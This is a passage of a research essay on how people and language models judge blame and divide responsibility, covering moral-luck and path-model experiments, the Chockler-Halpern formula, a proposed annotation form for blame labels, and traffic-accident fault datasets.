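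A follow-up experiment described a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, sure that they will kill him. The rival isn't allergic to poppy seeds. In one version he is unharmed, and in the other he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts already in the salad. The runner did the same thing for the same reason in both versions, but 34.5 percent of participants gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5 percent when the rival was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45 and 16 percent. Among participants who did choose a prison sentence, its length did not clearly differ between the two versions.

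Cushman calls this "blame blocking". Harm prompts people to look for its cause, and some who trace it to the hazelnuts never consider the runner's intention. The experiment used only one pair of stories, but it suggests that when annotators label blame, an unrelated accident can lead a sizeable minority of them to judge an attempted murder blameless.

### The path model of blame

Cushman's stories do not vary whether Jenny *should* have expected the burn, which is the usual question about a lapse. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) make this criticism in *A Theory of Blame* and propose a "path model" that covers negligence. The model describes the questions people answer when deciding whether to blame someone, and each question could become a field on an annotator's form.

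| Step | Field for the annotator | Answer for Ana, who forgot to mention the brake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | What happened that violated a norm? | Ben crashed on a bicycle with a faulty brake |
| Agent causality | Did this person help cause it? | Yes, by not warning him |
| Intentionality | Did the person bring it about on purpose? | No |
| Reasons, if intentional | Do the person's reasons justify it? | Does not apply |
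| Obligation, if unintentional | Should the person have prevented it? | Yes, she lent him the bicycle |
| Capacity, if unintentional | Could the person have foreseen and prevented it? | Yes, she knew about the brake |

If no person or group caused the event, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. For an intentional act, blame is low if the reasons justify it and high if they don't. For an unintentional act, blame requires both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. If the brake fails without warning and Ana has no reason to suspect it, the capacity field is "no" and she gets no blame. The form then records why she is not at fault, which a no-fault verdict alone does not.

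The event field must come first because it determines which of the later fields apply. Ben sped on purpose but did not crash on purpose. An annotator judging the speeding needs to know why he did it, since racing for fun is different from racing to fetch a doctor, while an annotator judging the crash needs to know whether he could have foreseen it. If the form doesn't specify the event, two annotators could disagree about intention because one is thinking of the speeding and the other of the crash.

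Malle and colleagues tested the order of the questions by giving people incomplete stories. Participants who could ask anything asked first about causes. Once they knew a person was the cause, they asked about intention, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. If the event was unintentional, they often asked whether the person could have prevented it, but also about background details and other people's involvement. When the researchers instead offered specific kinds of information, participants accepted the predicted kind most often and fastest, even with only two seconds to decide.

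The team that proposed the model ran these experiments. They provide more direct evidence about which facts people want than about how people combine those facts. There is also little direct evidence about obligation, because most studies use stories in which the person obviously had an obligation.

### Changing blame as facts arrive

Monroe and Malle gave people a short report such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most assume was an accident, and asked how much blame Eric deserved. They then added a fact and let people change their answer. Some learned whether Eric could have prevented the injury, which fits the assumption of an accident. Others learned his reason for doing it, which means it was deliberate. The second group took longer to update, as the path model predicts, because they had to change their assumption about intention. The delay also appeared in a follow-up study where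 most stories contained such a reversal, so surprise alone doesn't explain it.

In later experiments that Malle reviews, people adjusted blame in graded steps, raising it for unjustified reasons and lowering it for justified ones. Their first answers did not anchor later ones, although first guesses often do in other kinds of judgment. People took about 2.5 seconds to update their judgment.

This suggests an inexpensive way to collect informative labels. If annotators rate Ana after reading that she said nothing about the brake, again after learning that she forgot, and again after learning that Ben had phoned her during an emergency, the changes in their ratings show how much weight they give each excuse. A single verdict on the full story doesn't provide this information, however many people are asked.

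### Blame and dislike

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people react immediately to a harmful event and those involved, and that a negative reaction encourages them to read the evidence in whatever way supports blame. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, call this first reaction a hypothesis that later evidence can revise. They say that people follow the evidence when the reaction is weak, but when it is strong, they adjust their view of what the person caused, intended or could have foreseen to fit it.

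Their chapter reviews a series of experiments that keep the conduct or the harm the same and change something that ought not to matter:

- A speeding driver has an accident. People see him as more of a cause if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.
- A journalist, Joan, secretly puts a sedative in a friend's drink before a job interview, and the friend has an allergic reaction that Joan could not have foreseen. People think Joan intended the illness more, and blame her more for it, if she wanted to spoil the interview than if she wanted to help.
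- Unlikeable people get more blame for harm than likeable ones. The difference shrinks if participants read about extenuating circumstances before they learn what the person is like.

Malle replies that such evidence is indirect, because a detail meant to arouse dislike also invites relevant inferences. Readers may suppose that a man with cocaine in the house drives more recklessly. Malle accepts that motives can bias blame, especially where people have to imagine what someone could have known or done, but points out that people who blame others normally have to defend doing so. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* develops this argument, proposing that communities expect evidence for blame because blaming burdens everyone involved, and that this expectation also puts pressure on people's private judgments of blame.

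Alicke and colleagues concede that they have not established whether people change their views of cause or intention before or after assigning extra blame. Sometimes the changed views account for the extra blame, and sometimes they look like justifications for blame already assigned. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that people may go back and forth between blame and causation, with each judgment influencing the other.

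The Joan experiment is hard to explain with the path model. Her motive is a fair reason to blame her more for the sedative, but it has no bearing on whether she intended an allergic reaction she knew nothing about. The updating experiments don't rule out this kind of bias, because people can adjust blame sensibly with each new fact and still assign too much of it throughout to someone they dislike.

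If annotators' dislike of a person changes their answers about cause and intention, separate fields would not remove the bias. Describing the circumstances before the person's character might reduce it. Asking annotators to write down their reasons might also help, since anonymous raters otherwise face little of the social pressure that Malle relies on.

### The same questions put to language models

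Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested how 32 models assign responsibility and blame. Some of their stories adapt scenarios from the path model paper, and others are rewritten posts from r/AmItheAsshole. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one building but orders a strike on it anyway, and a soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. Each model rates the general, the platoon leader and the soldier as having no, low, medium or high responsibility, and rates their blame separately.

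The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human answer 58 percent of the time. Most models ranked people more accurately by blame than by responsibility, but were worse at choosing the exact level of blame. Two social psychologists supplied the human answers. They independently agreed on 86.8 percent of the questions, and Yu and colleagues discarded the rest, so the models fell well short even where the experts agreed.

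For the forum stories, the annotators also filled in five fields close to those of the path model: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability (whether the person had the practical means to prevent the harm) and obligation. They answered "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each. This shows that such fields are workable, but the foreknowledge field is too broad. The annotators marked it as present if the person knew of the danger or should have foreseen it, so recklessness and an honest oversight got the same answer.

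Yu and colleagues then studied five small models, with up to eight billion adjustable weights. They found patterns in the models' internal numbers that corresponded to each field, strengthened or weakened them, and checked whether the verdict changed. Strengthening intention or obligation tended to raise responsibility and blame, and weakening them tended to lower both. Controllability had the fewest reliable effects. Small models may be poor at using the excuse "I couldn't have prevented it", or the method may not have isolated controllability properly.

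All of these stories end badly, so the benchmark can't test whether luck affects models' judgments. Testing that would require Cushman's design, which gives the same act both harmful and harmless endings.

Other work tests influences that should be irrelevant. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced anger in models before they judged cases of negligence. It followed earlier experiments in which anger made people more punitive, though less so when they expected to account for their answers. When the researchers induced anger by altering the models' internal numbers, models that reasoned before answering tended to assign more blame and harsher punishment, as people do. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding self-critical remarks to a forum story shifted verdicts toward blaming the narrator. Such remarks may be honest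 admissions, but they may also come from someone who apologizes for everything, and a model that treats them as new facts will judge conscientious people too harshly.

A blame rating also doesn't determine what should be done next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes two patients who need the same scarce treatment, one of whom may have contributed to the illness, for example by drinking heavily. It asks separately whether that patient is responsible for the drinking, for the illness and for missing out on treatment, and then who should be treated. One option is to decide at random, so someone can hold the patient responsible for the illness without counting it against them in allocating treatment.

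### Excuses and luck in training data

A model trained only on permissibility gets little data about lapses. Under the wording of ETHICS, "not wrong" could apply whether Ana forgot about the brake, could not have known about it, or checked the bicycle carefully before lending it. The label gives the model no reason to treat these cases differently, although most people would blame Ana only in the first.

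Blame labels capture distinctions that acceptability labels miss, but they also depend partly on luck. Cushman gives the example of two drunk drivers who skid off an icy road in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a young girl and faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Both drivers would probably get the same acceptability label, while Peter would get a higher blame label. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and dataset builders can't avoid taking a side on it, because if they give annotators no instructions, the annotators' default judgments become the labels.

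Collecting stories from a forum can make the effect larger. Suppose that 1,000 people ride down the hill as fast as Ben and 50 of them crash. Annotators rate a rider's fault at 3 out of 10 after a safe ride and 6 after a crash, so the average over all riders is 3.15. But riders who got home safely have little reason to ask a forum whether they were in the wrong, so a dataset drawn from one would consist mostly of crashes and have an average near 6. A model trained on it could assign a typical ride about twice as much blame as the annotators would. The opposite mistake, assigning too little blame, is more dangerous. Most drunk drivers get home safely, and a model that has learned that a harmless ending lowers blame may treat their driving as a minor matter.

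Outcome effects can be reasonable. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, note that people may reason backwards from an outcome to what someone was thinking. If Jenny's partner gets a burn, readers may conclude that she hadn't thought about the heat as carefully as the story implies. This inference is sensible if the story leaves her state of mind open, but a mistake if it specifies what she believed. Malle also argues that blame can only make people more careful next time if it responds to accidents.

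Whether to keep luck in the labels depends on what the model is for. A system that predicts how Ben's friends will react needs it, because they will react to the crash. A system that advises Ben before he sets off should judge the risk he is about to take, because no one can know yet how the ride will end. One dataset can serve both purposes if it includes the same conduct with good and bad endings, and separate groups of annotators rate the two versions. If the same people rated both, many would probably repeat their first figure to look consistent.

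## Whether blame adds up to 100 percent

When annotators divide 100 percent of the blame between Ana and Ben, they can't raise one person's figure without lowering the other's. If they then learn that a mechanic had been careless with the brake too, they have to take points from Ana or Ben to give the mechanic any, although neither Ana nor Ben did anything different. This makes sense if blame is a fixed quantity that people split. If it isn't, the format makes annotators report that Ana or Ben is less to blame than before, which they may not believe.

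### Rating each person separately

Researchers can test whether blame adds up to 100 percent by having people rate everyone involved on separate scales, which leaves the total free to vary. Teigen and Brun (2011) found that the ratings add up to 100 percent for two people working together, but not for three or more. Nordbye and Teigen (2014) report this result in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, and add that people keep to a fixed total for larger groups if told to distribute a set number of points. A total of 100 may therefore come from the instructions.

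Nordbye and Teigen studied opponents instead of partners. Before and during the world chess championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Vishy Anand, they asked 141 people in Norway to imagine a clear win and a narrow win for each player. For each of these four results, participants rated how responsible each player was, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). They also rated the players' teams, the local conditions and chance.

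The ratings of the two players, averaged over the four results, added up to between 10.5 and 15.1, depending on the group of participants. Students questioned before the match gave the lowest total, but adding their ratings for the teams, the conditions and chance brings it to nearly 24, more than twice what a fixed sum would allow.

Nordbye and Teigen conclude that people don't split responsibility between opponents. That may be right, but the same participants also gave probabilities that added up to too much. They estimated the probability of each of the four results, only one of which could happen, so the total should have been at most 100 percent. Among chess players questioned after two games, the average total was 160.9 percent. Their responsibility ratings may also have exceeded 100 percent simply because they considered each scale on its own. The ratings show how people assign responsibility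 when nothing reminds them of a total, not whether they would reject a total on reflection.

Wording also affected the ratings. In a follow-up, 101 students assigned Carlsen more responsibility when the questionnaire described the results as his wins and losses than when it described the same results as Anand's. A forum story told from one person's point of view might similarly raise that person's rating. If annotators had to divide 100 percent of the blame, this would also lower the other person's share.

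Totals can also exceed 100 percent when people estimate their own part. Burnette and Forsyth, in *I Didn't Do It*, write that group members often take more responsibility for the group's results than others give them. If two flatmates each claim to do 60 percent of the housework, at least one is wrong, because their shares can't total more than 100 percent. Such totals are evidence that people misjudge their own part, but they aren't evidence that responsibility has no fixed total.

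Burnette and Forsyth studied student groups working on a task that mattered for their studies. Members claimed more responsibility in closed groups than in open groups, where membership could change. The researchers had predicted this because people overclaim less when they think of a group as separate individuals. An annotation form could apply this idea by asking annotators to consider each person in turn before dividing the blame.

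### Less blame for each member of a group

Some evidence supports the idea that blame gets diluted. LMU Munich's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* describes experiments in which people assigned less punishment to members of groups that had caused deaths, whether intentionally or by accident. The researchers attribute this to people lowering their estimate of what each cause contributed when a harm has several causes. If two parents neglect a child, for example, people assume each caused some unknown part of the damage.

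This explanation predicts that punishment will drop only when the group actively causes a concrete harm, and the experiments confirmed this prediction. The result fits Cushman's finding that what a person caused heavily affects how much people blame them but hardly affects judgments of wrongness.

But people can reduce each offender's punishment without dividing a fixed total between them. Suppose they give a lone offender 10 years in prison and each of two joint offenders eight. The total rises from 10 years to 16, whereas a fixed total would require five years each.

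### The dispute over the "pie fallacy"

Some philosophers think it is a mistake, which they call the "pie fallacy", to assume that responsibility for an outcome has a fixed total. In their view, how responsible someone is depends on that person, the outcome and the connection between them, so another guilty person makes a difference only by changing that connection.

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, notes that causation and responsibility both seem to come in degrees, but that the relation between them is complicated. Three of Bernstein's cases have become a standard test:

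- **One assassin:** An assassin shoots a victim dead.
- **Two sufficient bullets:** Two assassins shoot at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the victim.
- **Two necessary bullets:** Two assassins shoot at the same moment, but the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit.

Suppose two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each bullet does everything it would have done without the other. It would be strange if each assassin were only half as responsible for the murder because the other happened to shoot too. This case is a good reason to think that responsibility does not always divide among the people who cause a harm.

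The case is harder when both bullets are needed to kill the victim. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that each assassin is still as responsible as one who acts alone. Every fatal shot depends on other conditions, such as the absence of a wall in front of the victim, and Zimmerman saw no reason to treat dependence on another person differently. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain that by "fully" responsible Zimmerman means "with no diminution", not "solely" responsible.

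The best reply in defense of dividing blame is that a missing wall is only a background condition, while the second bullet is a cause of the death. Neither assassin killed the victim alone, so each did only part of the killing, and the more one contributed, the less the other must have. If responsibility depends on how much a person brought about, it should divide the same way.

This reply is convincing about how much each bullet contributed, but it doesn't establish a fixed total of responsibility among people. Suppose the second bullet came from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off. The remaining assassin contributed exactly as much as before, so he is no more responsible, but nobody holds the rest of the responsibility. His part is smaller because of how much his bullet contributed, not because someone else is guilty. Similarly, if Ben's speed reduces Ana's part in the crash, a patch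 of ice with the same effect would reduce it just as much.

Blame also depends on more than causal contribution. In all three cases, the first assassin makes the same decision for the same reasons and fires the same shot. Someone judging how badly he behaved could reasonably give him the highest rating every time.

### A formula for degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define degrees of responsibility exactly. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. For acts that weren't decisive, they count how many other things would have to change first:

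degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the person's act decisive. An act that is not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1. If five voters had switched, the vote would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, each winning voter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

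| Vote | k | Score of each winning voter | Sum of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1,001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |

None of these sums equals 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although the degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all".

The scores add up to 1 in some cases. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have shattered it, each scores 1/2. With three throwers, each would score 1/3. But if it takes both rocks to shatter the bottle, Suzy and Billy each score 1, for a total of 2.

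This reverses the reasoning about the assassins, where needing a second bullet was a reason to hold each of them less responsible. The formula measures how close an act came to being decisive, while the argument about the assassins concerns how much of the outcome an act produced. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

Chockler and Halpern also discuss cases that the formula handles poorly. The only voter in a 1–0 result scores the same as each winning voter in a 100–99 result, although responsibility for the second result seems more spread out. In another example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Many people would hold the first person more responsible. Chockler and Halpern write that both score 1/2, but this appears to be a slip.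 Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both score 1 by their own definition.

They mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory, as a possible alternative. It divides a fixed total according to the difference each person makes, averaged over every order in which the people could have joined. Applied to the winning voters, it gives each of them 1/6 of the total in a 6–5 vote and 1/11 in an 11–0 vote, so the shares add up to 1 in both cases. Mathematics can describe either view precisely, so it can't settle whether responsibility is divided among the people who share it.

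### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because a person can cause a harm without having had any reason to expect it. They list the situations that the person considered possible before acting, and average the degree of responsibility over them:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

For legal purposes, blame can instead be based on the probabilities the person should have assigned. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure gets no blame based on the doctor's own beliefs, but may get a lot under this standard if the danger is well documented.

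Suppose Ana should have seen a 30 percent chance that the brake would fail and that lending the bicycle would then be decisive for a crash. Her degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If Ben should have seen a 20 percent chance that his speed would be decisive, his degree of blame is 0.2. If Ana had no reason to suspect the brake, her degree of blame would be 0, even though lending the bicycle was a cause of the crash.

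Degrees of blame needn't add up to 1 either. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles is loaded with live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The blame adds up to 1 only because each marksman correctly thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he has the live bullets. If each were certain that he had them, each would have a degree of blame of 1, for a total of 10.

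This is still a narrow notion of blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they say moral questions require both.

### Comparing the formula with people's judgments

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested the formula with a computer game. Each of the 69 participants played on a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a diagram. They then rated all four players' responsibility for the team's win or loss on separate scales from 0 to 10.

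Different participants played under different rules. Under one rule, the team lost if any player's count was off by more than two. If the four players were off by 4, 1, 2 and 3, the first and last each did badly enough to lose the round alone, so neither was decisive. The formula gives each of them 1/2, or 5 on the ten-point scale, and gives the other two players 0. A simpler model, which assigns responsibility only for decisive acts, gives all four players 0.

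For each participant, Gerstenberg and Lagnado calculated the correlation between the ratings and each model's predictions. The median correlation was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the simpler model and 0.42 for a model based only on the size of each player's error. The formula fit best for 52 of the 69 participants. Still, participants also assigned more responsibility for larger errors, even when the size of the error made no difference to the result.

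These results don't rule out a fixed total. When several players each do badly enough to lose a round, dividing one unit of blame equally among them gives the same scores as the formula. Lagnado and colleagues describe a later experiment that distinguishes the two. A team of four won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. The researchers compared losses in which only C succeeded with losses in which only B succeeded.

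| Only successful player | Player A's blame by equal division | Player A's score by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Three players failed in both versions, so dividing blame equally would give A the same share in each. But participants blamed A more when C succeeded than when B did, as the formula predicts. This makes sense because the team no longer needed A when B succeeded.

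Lagnado and colleagues then found that the formula was incomplete. They had 40 people judge how responsible player A was for the results of various team games. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings. Adding a measure of how important A was to the team before the game raised this to 0.90, though the combined model also had adjustable weights, which the formula alone lacked.

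Importance sometimes outweighed decisiveness in participants' judgments. One comparison used two games in which all four members of a team failed. In the first, one success would have been enough to win, so player A scores 1 for decisiveness. In the second, all four had to succeed, so A scores only 1/4, because the other three would have had to succeed before A's failure made the difference. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible in the second game, where the team could not have won without A. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that importance also explains why one of many bystanders seems less responsible for not helping a victim than a lone bystander does. If any one bystander could have prevented the harm, each was decisive, but only the lone bystander was indispensable from the start.

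Lagnado and colleagues write that people don't just divide a fixed sum. The evidence against equal division is good, but people could still be dividing a fixed sum unequally. Participants in the last experiment rated only player A, so there is no total to check. The players also did nothing morally wrong by miscounting triangles or failing at a game, so these experiments are better evidence about causal responsibility than about blame.

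### Dividing a payment without dividing blame

Compensation has a fixed total, even if blame doesn't. The broken bottle in Chockler and Halpern's example belongs to Ned and is worth $100. If it took both Suzy's rock and Billy's to shatter it, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1, but Ned can't fairly collect $100 from each, because their payments have to add up to what he lost.

The division of a payment can also change without any change in blame. If Suzy and Billy each owe Ned $50 but Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy under joint and several liability, a common rule in American law. Her payment doubles, but Billy's lack of money doesn't make her throw any worse. The rule protects Ned when one of the people who harmed him can't pay.

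Punishment doesn't have to be divided among offenders the way compensation is, because it doesn't have to add up to a loss. Lagnado and colleagues point out that courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence just because several people committed the murder. The LMU experiments suggest that many people would treat each offender more leniently in such cases. This disagreement is about what each offender should receive, and dividing up a sum of money can't settle it.

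### Independent ratings, shares or both

Annotators should therefore rate each person's blame independently, and assign shares only if the project needs them. This way, the dataset builder doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute. An annotator who thinks blame divides can lower Ana's and Ben's ratings when the careless mechanic is added to the story, and one who disagrees can leave them unchanged. If both have to divide 100 percent, the second annotator can't express that view.

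The drawback of separate ratings is that annotators don't have to compare the people they rate. An annotator who rates Ana 8 and Ben 4 has probably judged Ana more harshly, but may not think she deserves exactly twice as much blame or should pay two-thirds of Ben's medical bills. A project that needs those judgments should ask annotators for them directly instead of calculating them from the ratings.

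The question about shares should also specify what annotators are dividing. "How much of the $10,000 loss should each person bear?" has a fixed total. "How much of the crash did each person cause?" is at least about parts of one event, although ice or a faulty brake may account for some of it. "What percentage of the blame does each person deserve?" makes sense only if blame has a fixed total, which neither the experiments nor the philosophical arguments have established.

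## A label with separate fields, and how to test it

The evidence on blame and shares of fault suggests that a label should record several judgments separately: how badly each person behaved, what excused them, which facts the annotator still lacks and, if a project needs it, how to divide the loss. The format below is a proposal for such a label. ETHICS, Scruples and the Norm Bank have nothing like it, although some traffic accident datasets have individual fields that are similar.

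The form starts by naming the people and the event, here Ben's crash, so that all annotators judge the same thing.

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of fault, for each person | How seriously was this person at fault for the crash? | Not at fault, slightly, moderately, seriously, extremely |
| Excuse or justification, for each person | What, if anything, lowers this person's fault? | Could not have known, could not have prevented it, had no duty to prevent it, had a good reason, made an honest mistake, nothing |
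| Missing facts | Which unstated fact would change your answers most? | A short text, or "none" |
| Share of the loss (optional) | How much of the cost should Ben bear? | Five bands, each 20 percentage points wide |

"Not at fault" comes first so that annotators decide whether someone was at fault before deciding how much, as juries do under *Hoffman*. They see the last question only if they find both people at fault. That question is about money because a loss has a fixed total and blame may not. The list of excuses follows the path model.

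No separate question is needed to measure the spread among annotators, because the dataset keeps every annotator's answers. The table below shows invented answers from 16 annotators to both versions of the story.

| Field | Ana forgets to mention the brake, Ben rides too fast | The brake fails without warning, Ben rides with care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's level | Not at fault 1, slightly 5, moderately 8, seriously 2 | Not at fault 15, slightly 1 |
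| Ben's level | Slightly 4, moderately 9, seriously 3 | Not at fault 16 |
| Ana's excuse | Honest mistake 12, nothing 4 | Could not have known 15, nothing 1 |
| Ben's excuse | Could not have known about the brake 10, nothing 6 | Could not have known 16 |
| Missing facts | Would a working brake have prevented the crash? | When did Ana last have the brake checked? |
| Ben's share of the loss | 20–40 percent 3, 40–60 percent 8, 60–80 percent 4 | Blank |

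In the second version, one annotator finds Ana slightly at fault and asks when she last had the brake checked. That question points to an incomplete story rather than a disagreement about values, and a vote of 15 to 1 would not have shown which it was.

A dataset builder can convert this label into any of the simpler ones. Fifteen of the 16 annotators put both people at fault in the first version, and 15 put neither at fault in the second. The conversion works only if each annotator's answers stay together. Separate totals for Ana and Ben would be the same whether half the annotators blamed both people and half blamed neither, or half blamed only Ana and half blamed only Ben.

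### Asking about facts or about fault

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a shortcut in which annotators answer only factual questions and the label is worked out from their answers. It found that this gives harsher labels than asking people for the judgment itself. In Ana's case, the shortcut would be to ask annotators whether she knew about the brake, whether she could have warned Ben and whether she did, and have a program work out from their answers whether she was at fault.

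The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of annotators marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and a program recorded a violation if they had marked any. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. For each rule, both groups labeled 2,000 images or comments, with 20 people per item.

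The factual questions produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Carelessness could explain part of it, since an annotator marking three features has three chances to create a violation by mistake. It can't explain all of it, because the factual group was also more likely to report 11 of the 12 features considered individually. Telling this group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken answer could harm someone.

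Models trained on the factual labels were harsher too, predicting more violations where people saw none. They were also less accurate at predicting people's direct judgments. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

Rules about dogs and lunches are very different from blame, and the gap might be smaller or even reversed for a story like Ben's. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for the level of fault directly and never calculate it from the excuses. The order of the questions probably matters less, since Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between judgments given before and after the questions about features. But people who judged violations also reported fewer features, so the excuse field isn't a neutral record of what happened. A project that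 needs a neutral record should get it from a separate group of annotators.

### Fault labels for traffic accidents

The nearest precedents come from motor insurance, where dividing fault is routine. An association of Korean insurers publishes a catalogue of 109 types of collision between cars, with possible divisions of liability for each. *Expert System for Presuming One's Negligence on a Car Accident* (1990) describes a program, developed in 1988 and 1989 for the Japanese insurer Nichido, that calculated both drivers' shares of the fault. More recently, the Korean company DB Insurance launched a service that determines fault from dashcam footage its customers upload, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DB Insurance Launches "AI Fault Determination System Using Black Box Footage"*. The article gives no accuracy figures.

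Several research datasets sort liability into classes. In *CADD*, Shen and Wu (2025) label the filming driver in 792 Chinese dashcam videos as either fully at fault or not at fault. Three annotators had to agree on each label, and traffic police settled disagreements. Each label also includes the traffic law that was broken. But Shen and Wu deliberately left out ambiguous cases, so the dataset has no label for shared fault.

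*AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) sorts 6,254 videos into three classes: one party mainly responsible, both equally responsible, and no accident. The first class requires more than 70 percent of the fault and the second roughly 50 to 60 percent, so a driver with 65 percent fits neither. No class covers a crash in which nobody was at fault, since "no accident" means there was no crash. *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) sorts about 1,000 videos into six patterns of responsibility, each linked to particular Chinese traffic laws.

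Other datasets use percentages. In *Split liability assessment in car accident using 3D convolutional neural network*, Lee and Lee (2023) rated the filming driver's share of liability in 1,267 videos on an 11-step scale from 0 to 100 percent. In *TrafficRAG*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,584 accidents with reports that divide liability. In *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tamura and Shin (2026) had a language model assign percentages that had to add up to 100.

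| Source | What the model predicts | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Lee | One of three accident types | 90.5% correct |
| Zhou and Zhang | Main, equal or no accident | 72.7% correct on accident videos |
| Yang and Zhang | One of six patterns | 86.4% correct |
| Li and colleagues, *TrafficRAG* | Liability percentages | Average error of 5.5 points |
| Tamura and Shin | Liability percentages | Average error of 4.9 points, 79.1% exactly right |

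Most of these results are weaker than they look. Lee and Lee's best model got 19 of only 21 test clips right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 97 percent. The model also only recognized wrong-way driving, a lane change or a rear-end collision, and the catalogue then supplied a share of 0, 30 or 100 percent, so the model never learned to judge fault. Lee and Lee chose this method because accidents with the same share can look completely different. For example, a driver hit while parked and a driver hit by a car on the wrong side of the road both have a share of 0.

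The clips were also one-sided. The filming driver had no fault in more than 60 percent of the full set, which Lee and Lee attribute to people not posting videos of their own mistakes.

Language models supplied some of the labels used to test language models. In Yang and Zhang's dataset, a language model proposed each label after reading a description of the accident, and people then checked it. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, got 79.6 percent right from similar text, so part of the accuracy may come from one language model matching another's answers. A language model produced all of Tamura and Shin's labels, which they warn against treating as legal ground truth. Their small trained model matched the exact percentage 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for GPT-5, which had no such training. But GPT-5 came within 10 points as often as the trained model matched exactly. The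 training seems to have taught the small model which round numbers the labeling model tended to use.

*TrafficRAG* offers the most useful lesson for annotators. Without reference material, its predictions of liability were off by 31.8 points on average. Traffic laws alone cut the error to 23.6 points, and past cases alone cut it to 15.7. Using both cut it to 10.4, and selecting laws and cases that fit each other cut it to 5.5. The division of liability evidently depends heavily on how people have divided it before. Annotators who rate fault would probably agree more if they first saw a few rated examples, though they would also pick up the opinions of whoever rated those examples.

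### Splitting blame and blaming victims

A model trained on labels for two people might learn to find some fault with both in every quarrel, because a divided verdict sounds balanced and seldom looks absurd. Mistral 7B chose shared fault far more often than the forum did, even without such training. Splitting the blame would usually be wrong in traffic accidents too. Lee and Lee cite a Korean insurance institute's figure that one side was fully liable in 80 percent of reported accidents.

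Annotators can more easily avoid spreading blame wrongly when they rate each person's level of fault separately, such as Ben "seriously" and Ana "not at fault", than when they divide the blame into percentages. This helps only if the training stories include plenty of cases in which one person is at fault. A test must also count how often the model blames both people when only one is at fault, because a model that always answers "both" will recognize every case of shared fault.

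The second danger is that asking about everyone's fault encourages annotators to find some in the victim. If a thief takes Ana's bicycle from an unlocked shed, an annotator could mark Ana "slightly at fault" because a lock might have prevented the theft, although most people would probably blame only the thief. Mock jurors studied by Feigenson and colleagues tended to fault accident victims, which gives some support to this worry.

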